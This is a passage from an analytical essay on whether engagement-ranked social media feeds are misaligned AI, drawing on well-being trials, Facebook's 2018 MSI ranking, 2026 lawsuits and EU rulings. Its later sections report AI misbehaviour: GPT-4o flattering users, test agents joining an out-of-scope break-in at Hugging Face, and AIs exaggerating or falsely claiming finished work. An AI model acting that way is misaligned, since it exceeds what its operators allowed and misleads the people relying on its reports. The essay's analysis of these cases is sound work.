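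These researchers disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. Ferguson treats his estimate as no effect, though it is larger than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook and treat as a real effect. The interpretations differ because the Facebook estimate is more precise, coming from an experiment with more than five times as many participants as the 32 trials combined. Most of the results are compatible with a small average benefit. The larger figures may reflect longer breaks and more distressed participants, or small trials whose participants knew what the researchers hoped to find.

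But these are mostly trials of adults. Neither the digital addiction study nor the 2020 deactivation experiment admitted anyone under 18. The closest result to evidence on minors in the deactivation experiment is for women aged 18 to 24, whose mood improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. People over 35 benefited more than younger people from leaving Facebook.

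For younger teenagers, the argument relies heavily on surveys and on studies that follow people over time. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that where such studies find a link, the reason is that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch say that the studies she cites don't support this, and point to a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. Statistical controls may not settle the matter. When Allcott's team applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

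Haidt and Rausch also rely on natural experiments, which use events outside researchers' control to compare people with and without access. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened when fast internet arrived, especially among young people. One American study, covering 2000 to 2008, found the opposite, which the researchers attributed to a stronger local economy. Fast internet brings games, pornography and streaming as well as social media, so these studies can't show that feeds caused the harm.

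Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the evidence by the standard of a civil trial, in which the side with the more probable case wins, because they think needlessly keeping children off social media would do little harm. By that standard, their conclusion that the platforms aren't safe for adolescents is reasonable, particularly since the harms they count include sexual harassment and bullying as well as depression. Their argument that social media helped cause the decline in young people's mental health since the early 2010s is less well supported. Experiments lasting a few weeks, in which one person leaves social media and her friends stay, can't measure what happened when a whole generation joined.

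### What ranking adds

Like the political experiments in which people left a platform, these trials can't isolate the effect of ranking. Deactivating an account also removes notifications, like counts, infinite scroll, autoplay and other people's photos. A time limit blocks all of these too once it is reached.

Some of the harm evidently occurs without a ranked feed. One of the natural experiments used Facebook's spread across American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their campus, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed during the rollout. Students could still look up classmates and compare themselves with them, so social comparison is a plausible cause.

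Regret doesn't closely match how much a platform relies on ranking either. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 50% wished X had never been invented and 47% wished the same of TikTok, but only 15% did of YouTube, which also depends on a recommender. But a court filing by Nebraska's attorney general quotes internal TikTok research in which every participant found it especially hard to manage their time there, compared with other platforms. TikTok relies heavily on its algorithm, but it also plays short videos one after another, and this research can't separate the effects of the two.

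Experiments that change the feed itself provide more direct evidence. The historian Rebecca Lemov recounts one in the Harvard Gazette, published by Facebook researchers in 2014, in which the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge. Their later behavior suggested that their mood had shifted slightly. The experiment shows that the selection of posts can affect feelings, but researchers chose the change, not an algorithm optimizing for engagement. The political experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X found that algorithmic ranking increases use, but in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, six months of altered ranking left well-being unchanged.

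A feature can increase use whether or not people want to spend the extra time. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. They ask for more research to tell the two kinds apart. The two-selves model makes nearly the same distinction.

The time limits are the clearest evidence that people's use goes against their own considered wishes, because participants chose the limits in advance, kept them for weeks and would give up money for them. The bonus shows only that use is habitual, and small improvements in mood after leaving don't show that anyone had wanted to leave. None of these findings isolates the optimizer as the cause. To test whether it is, researchers could randomly assign people to a chronological feed or one ranked for engagement, keep every other feature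 the same, and then offer both groups time limits. If the people with the ranked feed set tighter limits, or paid more to keep them, the ranking would be responsible for the difference.

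## Corporate choice or AI misalignment

Even if that trial showed that ranking by engagement makes people use a platform more than they wish to, step (5) of Russell's argument would still need a defence. That step places the fault in the objective that people gave the machine. A critic can answer that the machine had no fault. The company wanted engagement, the system delivered it, and advertisers paid for it. The company then learned that the system was harming people and left it running. On this view the harm is the result of an ordinary business decision, and no theory of AI is needed to explain it. Similarly, a machine that rolls cigarettes well makes a dangerous product, but its engineers wouldn't call it misaligned.

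The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If the company picked a bad objective by mistake, its engineers can look for a better one. But a company that prefers the harmful objective because it is profitable won't adopt a better one until a court, a regulator or a competitor forces it to.

Rosenstein (2026), in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*, calls the cause "economic misalignment". He helped create the like button as a young engineer at Facebook, hoping it would connect friends, and he thinks it went wrong because addiction is more profitable than connection. He contrasts this with technical alignment, which concerns the gap between what people want, what they ask for and what they get, as when someone asks for a clean house and gets one flooded with bleach. He argues that even an AI system without that gap would be put to whatever use the economy rewards.

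Nick Couldry, who studies media and data, goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He writes about the most advanced AI models rather than feeds, and he takes seriously the fear that their makers are losing the ability to check what the models are doing. But he considers this a symptom of capitalism. Computation developed almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency, he argues, will inevitably conflict with the broad goals of human life. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as technological problems, and attributes most of how companies develop and use AI to gaps in old political and economic systems. By this distinction, a feed that accurately predicts who will comment on what has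 no technological problem.

Rosenstein and Couldry both keep the word "misalignment" but apply it to companies and economies instead of machines. Rosenstein even accuses corporations of "reward hacking", the AI researchers' term for scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the critic's original accusation. If capitalism makes the conflict inevitable, the executives who kept a harmful feed were also doing what their surroundings rewarded, and the blame moves from them to the economy. Holding a company responsible for a choice requires showing what it knew and what else it could have done.

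Russell can also accept that the company chose the objective, since that is what step (5) asserts. King Midas also chose his wish and got exactly what he asked for. The more important difference is who suffers. Midas lost his own food and daughter, so he wanted the wish undone. A platform's owner keeps the profits while other people bear most of the loss, and so has much less reason to want the objective changed.

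### Whose goals the system should serve

The economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit separate these two situations in their 2022 paper *Aligned with Whom?* Direct alignment is about whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. Social alignment is about the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Korinek and Balwit argue that failures of direct alignment call for better engineering, whereas failures of social alignment call for governance, because they usually come from a conflict between the operator's goals and the group's. Governance here means rules and institutions that can settle such conflicts.

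Whether a feed is misaligned therefore depends on the principal. Take a feed that raises engagement partly by promoting arguments.

| Principal | What the principal wants | Does the feed serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Revenue | Yes, while users and advertisers stay |
| The company, by its public statements | Closer friendships and users' well-being | Not if the arguments crowd these out |
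| The user | Posts she would ask to see | Partly; on Twitter in 2023, slightly overall but not on politics |
| Society | Reliable news and tolerable politics | Probably not |

The critic has the first row in mind, and Russell the last two. Much of their disagreement disappears once they make that clear. Some remains because a company's researchers and its chief executive may want different things, and what the company tells the public may differ from what either wants.

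An operator can fail in both ways at once. Suppose a company can choose among three rankings for its feed, and that we can quantify its profit and the harm to everyone else for each.

| Ranking | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A company that cares even slightly about other people would choose B over A, because B costs it nothing. If it is using A, it has probably made a mistake that information could correct. But moving from B to C would cost the company 2, so it may refuse even if it understands the harm, and in that case more information wouldn't help. If a law made the company pay for more than two-thirds of the harm it caused, C would become the most profitable choice.

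One way to tell a mistake from a decision is to ask what the company would have lost by fixing the problem, and what its managers believed it would lose. Outsiders can't find this out for most platforms. Facebook is an exception, because it changed its feed in 2018 and a former employee later leaked internal documents.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He said he wanted to bring people closer to their friends and family and to protect their well-being. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement.

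Frances Haugen copied documents before leaving the company, and Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal drew on them for their September 2021 article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* They found a second, less public motive. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and the decline worried the company.

The objective gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, 5 for a reshare without added text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The formula did not distinguish long sympathetic comments from long insults, so before multipliers, 8 long, furious comments counted for more than 200 likes.

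Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties had turned towards outrage and sensationalism because these brought in comments and reactions. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm.

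Staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the system predicted long chains of users would reshare. Early tests on posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost for those subjects. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, briefed Zuckerberg on removing it more widely. According to her memo, he was open to a test, but the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

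Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post described how Facebook treated the angry reaction in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (October 2021). By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In September 2020, after years of argument among its staff, the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before.

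At each stage we can ask whether Facebook chose the objective, whether it chose the effect, and whether it kept the effect after learning of it.

| Stage | Chose the objective? | Chose the effect? | Kept it once known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2018 | Yes | The published memos don't show that anyone wanted angrier posts | It had not yet seen the results |
| Internal warnings, 2018–2019 | Yes, by leaving it in use | No | Yes, while staff studied the problem and worked on remedies |
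| Decision on the reshare boost, April 2020 | Yes | No, though it now knew what to expect | Yes, except for posts about health and civic matters |
| Angry reactions, September 2020 | It corrected this part | No | No |

The launch fits Russell's account fairly well. People chose a measure of what they said they wanted, and the system raised that measure but produced something else. The ranking model predicted which posts would draw comments, and publishers and political parties learned to write such posts, so no employee had to select the outrage. The comparison with the cigarette machine fails on this point because a tobacco company knows what it puts in its cigarettes.

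A critic could still say that Facebook should have expected arguments to rise when it gave a comment 30 times the weight of a like. That would make the launch careless, which is a human fault, but Russell warns about exactly this kind of carelessness in choosing an objective.

The critic's account fits the events of April 2020 better. Zuckerberg had heard about the problem and about a remedy that had worked in tests, and he wouldn't apply it widely if it reduced MSI by much. But his reason is odd if only profit mattered. In 2018 he had presented MSI as a way of putting users' well-being ahead of engagement, yet two years later a likely fall in MSI was the reason for rejecting a change meant to make the feed healthier. The memos are consistent with two explanations. MSI may always have been a respectable name for engagement, or managers may have come to treat the proxy as the goal, which is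 the same error that Russell attributes to machines.

This evidence is limited because Haugen chose which documents to copy and reporters chose which to quote. Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that the company had a team to find and limit this. The memos describe angrier and less accurate posts, but they don't establish that users became angrier people, and the 2020 experiment that removed reshared posts found no notable change in political attitudes. Facebook knowingly kept a worse feed, but how much that feed damaged politics is a separate and harder question.

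### A verdict in Los Angeles

Courts have to decide who was responsible for harm without first settling whether a system was misaligned. On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman known in court as KGM. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she became addicted and that this made her mental health problems worse.

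The jury found the companies negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, of which Meta was to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on each claim. Jurors voted 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026).

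The jury's answers mainly concern whether the companies kept an effect they knew about. Jurors decided that both companies knew the design or operation of their platforms was dangerous to minors, or was likely to be, and failed to warn adequately. They also found that both had acted with malice. Under California law, malice includes some conduct that consciously disregards other people's safety, so a company can act with malice without having harm to children as a goal.

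The verdict is less informative about ranking. US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos that KGM had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Recommendations were among the features she complained of, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, but jurors who had to ignore content could not judge much about a system that mainly selects it. Most of her case would have been the same if Instagram had shown her the same endless feed in chronological order.

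KGM also didn't have to prove that social media was the sole or main cause of her problems, only that it was a substantial factor. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos since it introduced them. The jury mostly rejected these arguments, but its decision about one person is not an estimate of how feeds affect adolescents in general.

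Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. More than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts at the time, and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader. In New Mexico, a separate jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had misled users about how safe its platforms were for children.

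### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta settled a federal case that 29 states had brought in 2023. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. They also accused it of unlawfully collecting data about children under 13. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the two sides settled in the second week of the trial, after testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former insider. He said that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged.

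The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app. Meta had promoted it publicly, but an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review (2026). This evidence concerns the company's honesty rather than how its algorithms worked, but it still supports the corporate-choice objection if Meta knew that hardly anyone used the remedy it was advertising.

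Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the same day news reports first described it as proposed. Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion, of which it guarantees roughly $12 billion over ten years. It owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok introduce comparable protections and pay matching sums, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

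The settlement does not establish that the states' allegations were true. Meta denied them throughout, and no jury ruled on them. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a long trial and thousands of related lawsuits would be worse for business. The judge's approval means only that she considered the terms fair.

The terms show that little of the case was about ranking. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a lockout from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can remove either. Meta must silence most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts on minors' posts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check its compliance. Only one of the main terms directly concerns the recommender. It requires Meta to offer young users a feed without personalized ranking, but Meta can still rank the standard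 feed for engagement.

### Europe and the engagement objective

European regulators have come closer to addressing the objective itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Under that standard, the Commission doesn't have to decide whether a company wanted an effect.

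In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It asked the company to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". On 10 July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. It suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and basing recommendations less on engagement, according to Erkul Dayanç (2026), in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*.

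On 6 November the Commission objected that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok's "For You" algorithm recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This concern covers the teenager whom a myopic feed leads from one dieting video to the next. The Commission also concluded that the "not interested" button might not be enough to change the feed. According to ČT24's Czech report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, this is because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's wish to see less of something.

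The Commission therefore asked TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, and suggested that it stop using viewing time to choose videos. In effect, the Commission accepted step (2), that what people watch is a poor guide to their interests. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior EU official admitted the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model. This case is the closest of these to Russell's complaint, though the Commission alleges a simple feedback loop and doesn't claim that the algorithm plans to change anyone.

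None of these findings is final. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence and respond. The Commission can fine a company only if it confirms a breach, and the fine can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. As of 6 November, the Commission had not fined TikTok in this investigation, according to the Romanian report *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*.

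The Commission proposed the KIDS Act, on children's use of online services, in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act, on consumer protection, in November. Neither is yet law. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions. When the Digital Fairness Act was proposed, the European Parliament and the member states had not yet taken positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

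The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects that an "off" switch hidden in the settings again puts all the responsibility on users, even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Her group wants feeds without personalized recommendations to be the default, as The Brussels Times reports in *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The 1.8% figure for "Take a Break" gives her objection some support. Most participants in the digital addiction experiment did keep the limits they set, but they were adults using an app that enforced those limits.

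### What a well-meaning operator would do

Both descriptions can be true. The system pursued an objective that differed from users' interests, and the company chose that objective and profited from it. But almost any business that harms outsiders fits both descriptions, including the tobacco company, so the AI description adds something only if the harm would have arisen even under an operator who didn't want it.

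There are reasons to think that recommender systems would cause similar problems even if the companies running them meant well. The well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model still makes its feed too hard to leave. Facebook's 2018 change is a possible real example, if we believe Zuckerberg's stated aim. A public broadcaster or a charity that ranked posts by predicted comments would probably promote arguments too. Like a company, it would have plenty of clicks and few survey answers.

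But the harm should not have lasted as long as it did. Facebook's staff had reported the side effects and were working on remedies within about two years of the launch. A well-meaning operator who trusted its staff could have removed the reshare boost for all topics in April 2020 and stopped rewarding angry reactions soon after the 2019 findings. The company's decisions therefore explain much of why the problem continued, although a mistaken objective can explain how it began.

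Even a well-meaning operator would have to decide what to optimize instead. The Twitter audit suggested that giving users what they ask for would make feeds calmer but narrower, so good intentions alone wouldn't settle whose interests the feed should serve.

Better ranking can also reduce user activity, and the evidence on how much is mixed. Facebook saw no measurable drop in activity when it removed the weight on angry reactions. This was a move from A to B in the three made-up rankings. Facebook could have made it years earlier without losing activity, so greed alone can't explain the delay. Its managers may have overestimated the loss or given the problem too little attention.

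Another Facebook experiment resembled the choice between B and C. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, New York Times, November 2020) describes how the company asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". It trained a model to predict the answers and ranked the bad posts lower. People saw fewer of them, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in the feed and didn't reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it. "Misaligned AI" is a poor name for that decision, because Facebook had measured both effects and chose to demote bad posts only as far as it could without losing visits.

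Outside researchers have found that the milder alternatives they can test reduce engagement little, if at all. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative algorithms changed people's daily use of X by about half a minute or less, and some raised it. But the benefits were also small, and nobody has shown that a company could remove most of the harm with so little loss of engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, protecting users' preferences reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-horizon system.

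A company can lose more by acting alone, because users who find its feed dull can open a rival's. Meta's settlement reflects this concern. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". Meta's commitment to the time limits and the night-time block lasts five years, and extends to ten if other platforms sign on. Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals bound by the same rules. But if Mahoney is right, a well-meaning executive at one company could have only a limited effect, which supports Rosenstein's diagnosis more than a purely personal one.

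Rosenstein doubts that regulation will be enough, since corporations have long found ways around rules that limit their profits. The Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time, which would be harder to get around than a warning screen because it would remove one of the signals the company optimizes. The rule would also be crude, because viewing time helps TikTok learn both that someone likes cooking videos and that she can't look away from dieting videos. A feed that ignored viewing time might serve both kinds of interest worse.

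## What the case shows about more capable AI

Step (6) of Russell's argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and it treats today's feeds as a small sample of what a more capable optimizer would do. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says feeds give "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with". Their algorithms aren't particularly intelligent, he writes, but they affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. After listing the damage, he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. If a machine's objective is wrong, more intelligence makes it better at achieving that wrong objective, so Russell rejects the assumption that more intelligence is always better, which he thinks has driven AI research throughout its history.

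He also told the Guardian, as Davis reports, that a machine could pose a serious risk without being more intelligent than humans at everything, and he used feeds as an example. Quanta Magazine (2020) similarly describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a robot told to make paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory, then turns to feeds and says that misaligned AI is already a problem.

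Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs", in a tweet quoted in Jasmine Sun's newsletter jasmi.news. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he says the algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. His explanation is close to the two-selves model. It needs only steps (1) and (2) of Russell's argument, so it could be true even if no feed has ever changed what anyone wants.

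In a September 2026 article that Social Europe republished, the economist Daron Acemoglu connects feeds with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. He argues that AI companies train models to raise imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and test scores, and that this leads models to cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers confidently. He says social media went wrong through the same preoccupation with fast growth and a few narrow metrics, and that repeating the mistake with more capable systems could do far more harm. Yet he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better, so he and Russell use the same precedent to support different forecasts.

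### Three claims of increasing strength

Someone who cites feeds as a warning about AI could be making any of these claims:

1. A badly chosen objective can do harm on a large scale.
2. Companies may keep a harmful objective when it pays.
3. More capable systems will pursue wrong objectives even when people try to stop them.

Feeds are good evidence that a bad objective can do harm at scale. When Facebook set how much weight a comment carried in its feed ranking in 2018, publishers and political parties changed what they wrote. Even a slight effect can add up, as Altman says of small misalignments in ChatGPT, which are multiplied across hundreds of millions of users.

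Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay urging people to work on recommender systems, tried to estimate the total harm from feeds. They estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years of human time every year. If that time is 1% worse than it would be with a well-aligned recommender, the loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is an assumption, which they call conservative, and the experiments don't clearly support it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, six months of altered ranking left well-being unchanged. By the same arithmetic, a 1% benefit would be a million years gained. A single objective can affect an enormous number of people through feeds, but the size of the average harm is still uncertain.

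The evidence that companies may keep a harmful objective is stronger because Facebook's own documents record its decisions. This lesson also carries over most easily to advanced AI, since it is about companies and doesn't depend on how the technology works.

OpenAI has already faced a similar temptation, and it decided to build a feed even though its chief executive considered feeds misaligned. A few months after Altman's essay, the company launched Sora, a social media app with a TikTok-style feed of AI-generated videos. *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the company voiced those worries as it introduced the app. *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* (Zeff, 2025) reports that several current and former researchers were uneasy, including John Hallman, who wrote that "AI-based feeds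 are scary". Launching a feed doesn't prove that its objective is harmful, and OpenAI may have meant to avoid the usual mistakes.

Sun describes a closer parallel in ChatGPT. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, then the default model, praised almost anything, including absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. She argues that a product company should have expected this, because it tests new versions on users and releases the ones that raise measures such as the number of "thumbs up" reactions, provided no obvious side effects appear. OpenAI could make the model less flattering, and eventually did. She therefore sees the misalignment as one between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want from AI and the answers they approve of. A "thumbs up" has the same weakness as a click, because people may approve of an answer that is bad for them.

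Feeds provide almost no evidence that more capable systems will pursue wrong objectives even when people try to stop them. Sun recounts an analogy by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old orphan inherits $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to manage it. The applicants include saints, who would look after the child's long-term interests, sycophants, who would spend the money on candy to win the child's approval, and schemers, who would take it for themselves. A feed is a reasonable example of a sycophant. A system that would resist changes to its objective is a schemer, and nobody has shown that a feed behaved like one.

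The recommender case should only slightly change someone's estimate of whether highly capable AI systems will resist correction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that they will. She then learns that companies ran simple systems with harmful objectives and kept them because they were profitable. Suppose she would have expected this with 90% probability if capable systems will resist correction, and 85% if they won't. Her estimate should rise only to about 31%, because ordinary commercial incentives make this history about equally likely either way.

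The simulations support Russell a little more. The recommender that polarized simulated users found a tactic nobody had programmed, and a system that resisted correction would also have to find tactics its designers hadn't intended. But the simulated users couldn't retrain the recommender or switch it off, so it never had to overcome an attempt to correct it.

### Recommenders as a practice ground

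Vendrov and Nixon suggest that improving recommenders might teach researchers how to align advanced AI, even if present recommenders are weak evidence of how it will behave. The two problems overlap, and a recommender lets researchers test ideas on real people at a scale no laboratory can match.

Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate recommenders, so a recommender that withstood them would have passed a harder test than most companies could set themselves. Recommenders also collect plenty of feedback of mixed quality, which is probably the kind that developers of advanced AI will have to learn from. Users could describe their aims in words, such as getting fitter or seeing friends more often, and a system that turned those aims into good recommendations would need some of the same skills as an AI that understood human goals in general. The sliders that let X users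 choose which values to see more of are a similar experiment.

Vendrov and Nixon guess that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the alignment problem for advanced AI, though they can imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%. They combine this with an estimate by 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI safety would cut the risk by about 1%. Together, these give a 0.01–0.1% reduction in risk, which would still be valuable if the risk is as serious as they think. Vendrov adds that he has very low confidence that these numbers mean anything.

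Some advocates of aligned recommenders expect companies to adopt them once someone shows that they are practical and profitable. They see two obstacles: the research is hard, and its benefits would go to everyone, so no single company wants to pay for it. They give less weight to the possibility that such systems aren't worth much to a company. They should probably give it more, because a company may not want to make full use of a solution even when one exists. Facebook, for example, demoted posts that users considered "bad for the world" only as far as it could without losing visits.

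Their essay also lists ways the work could backfire. A system that can reduce anger can also increase it. A partly aligned feed might suppress justified anger, such as the response to a genocide. The danger most relevant to step (6) is false confidence. If feeds became visibly kind and reliable, people might hand more decisions to other AI systems, even though the methods that worked on feeds could fail on more capable systems.

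Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had summarized Russell's book, objected in the essay's comments that anyone worried about advanced AI should work on whatever would help most with that, and he didn't expect it to be recommenders. He and one of the essay's authors also disagreed about whether recommenders plan. The author said that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning could produce and carry out complex new sequences of actions to achieve an objective. Shah thought most systems trained this way were better described as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. What companies have since published about their feeds fits Shah's description better, since much of the reinforcement learning in newer feeds looks only one item ahead. Practising on such systems could teach researchers a lot about what people want,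 but little about controlling a machine that can work out how to get around a safeguard.

### How a ranker differs from a more capable system

A ranker, the model that puts posts in order, has no representation of the people who oversee it. Its inputs describe users and posts, and the published designs include nothing about the engineers who might retrain it. By Everitt and colleagues' test, a ranker rewarded for the next click has no incentive to influence those engineers, because its reward doesn't depend on what they do later. A ranker differs in this way from a system that can read its instructions and work out what its supervisors are checking. Overseers can still miss the harm a ranker does, because a feed can look successful by the company's measures even when nothing has tried to deceive the company.

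A ranker also doesn't resist correction. When Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero, the ranking changed and misinformation fell. The change was delayed because people had argued about it for years. Russell could reply that a profitable system doesn't need to defend itself, because its owners will do so. That describes what happened at Facebook well, but it supports the claim about companies. If a court orders a company to change its feed, the feed will change. Russell's more capable machine is frightening because such an order might not be enough to change it.

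Correction may also come too late for the users. On X, people who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, and their opinions didn't move back. The algorithm didn't resist correction, but stopping a system doesn't undo its effects, which matters for anyone who expects to fix an advanced AI system after seeing what goes wrong.

Another difference is how engineers make corrections. The most important weights in a ranking formula are a short list of numbers that people choose and can quickly change. A large language model also has "weights", but these are billions of numbers set by training, with no labels showing which ones produce a behaviour such as flattery. To change the model's behaviour, developers usually have to train it further. Acemoglu suspects that each round of training for a specific task distorts a model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody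 can foresee, though he says it is impossible to know for sure. Editing a ranker is easier but not always safer. In 2018, Facebook's engineers knew exactly how many points a comment would earn, but they couldn't predict from that what political parties would write to get comments.

Finally, a feed's harm is diffuse. It makes evenings a little worse and feelings a little colder for millions of people, and nobody can trace a given effect to a given post. Some harms from advanced AI would be similar. A chatbot that flatters its users may slightly worsen the judgment of each one. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was less interested in killer robots than in "very subtle societal misalignments", which could do harm without anyone intending it. Feeds are a useful precedent for these harms, but a poor guide to a system that does something drastic within hours.

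In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In its recorded reasoning, one agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No one at OpenAI had asked for the attack or profited from it, so it is much easier to attribute to the system than a feed's promotion of angry posts is.

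In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this was a failure of direct alignment, because the agents did something their own operator didn't want. A profitable feed that harms its users is mainly a failure of social alignment. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes less dramatic failures of direct alignment, in which AI systems exaggerate their work, play down problems and claim to have finished tasks they plainly haven't. A developer has its own reasons to fix these faults, since they make the product worse, but the owner of a profitable feed may have no such reason to fix the harm to users.

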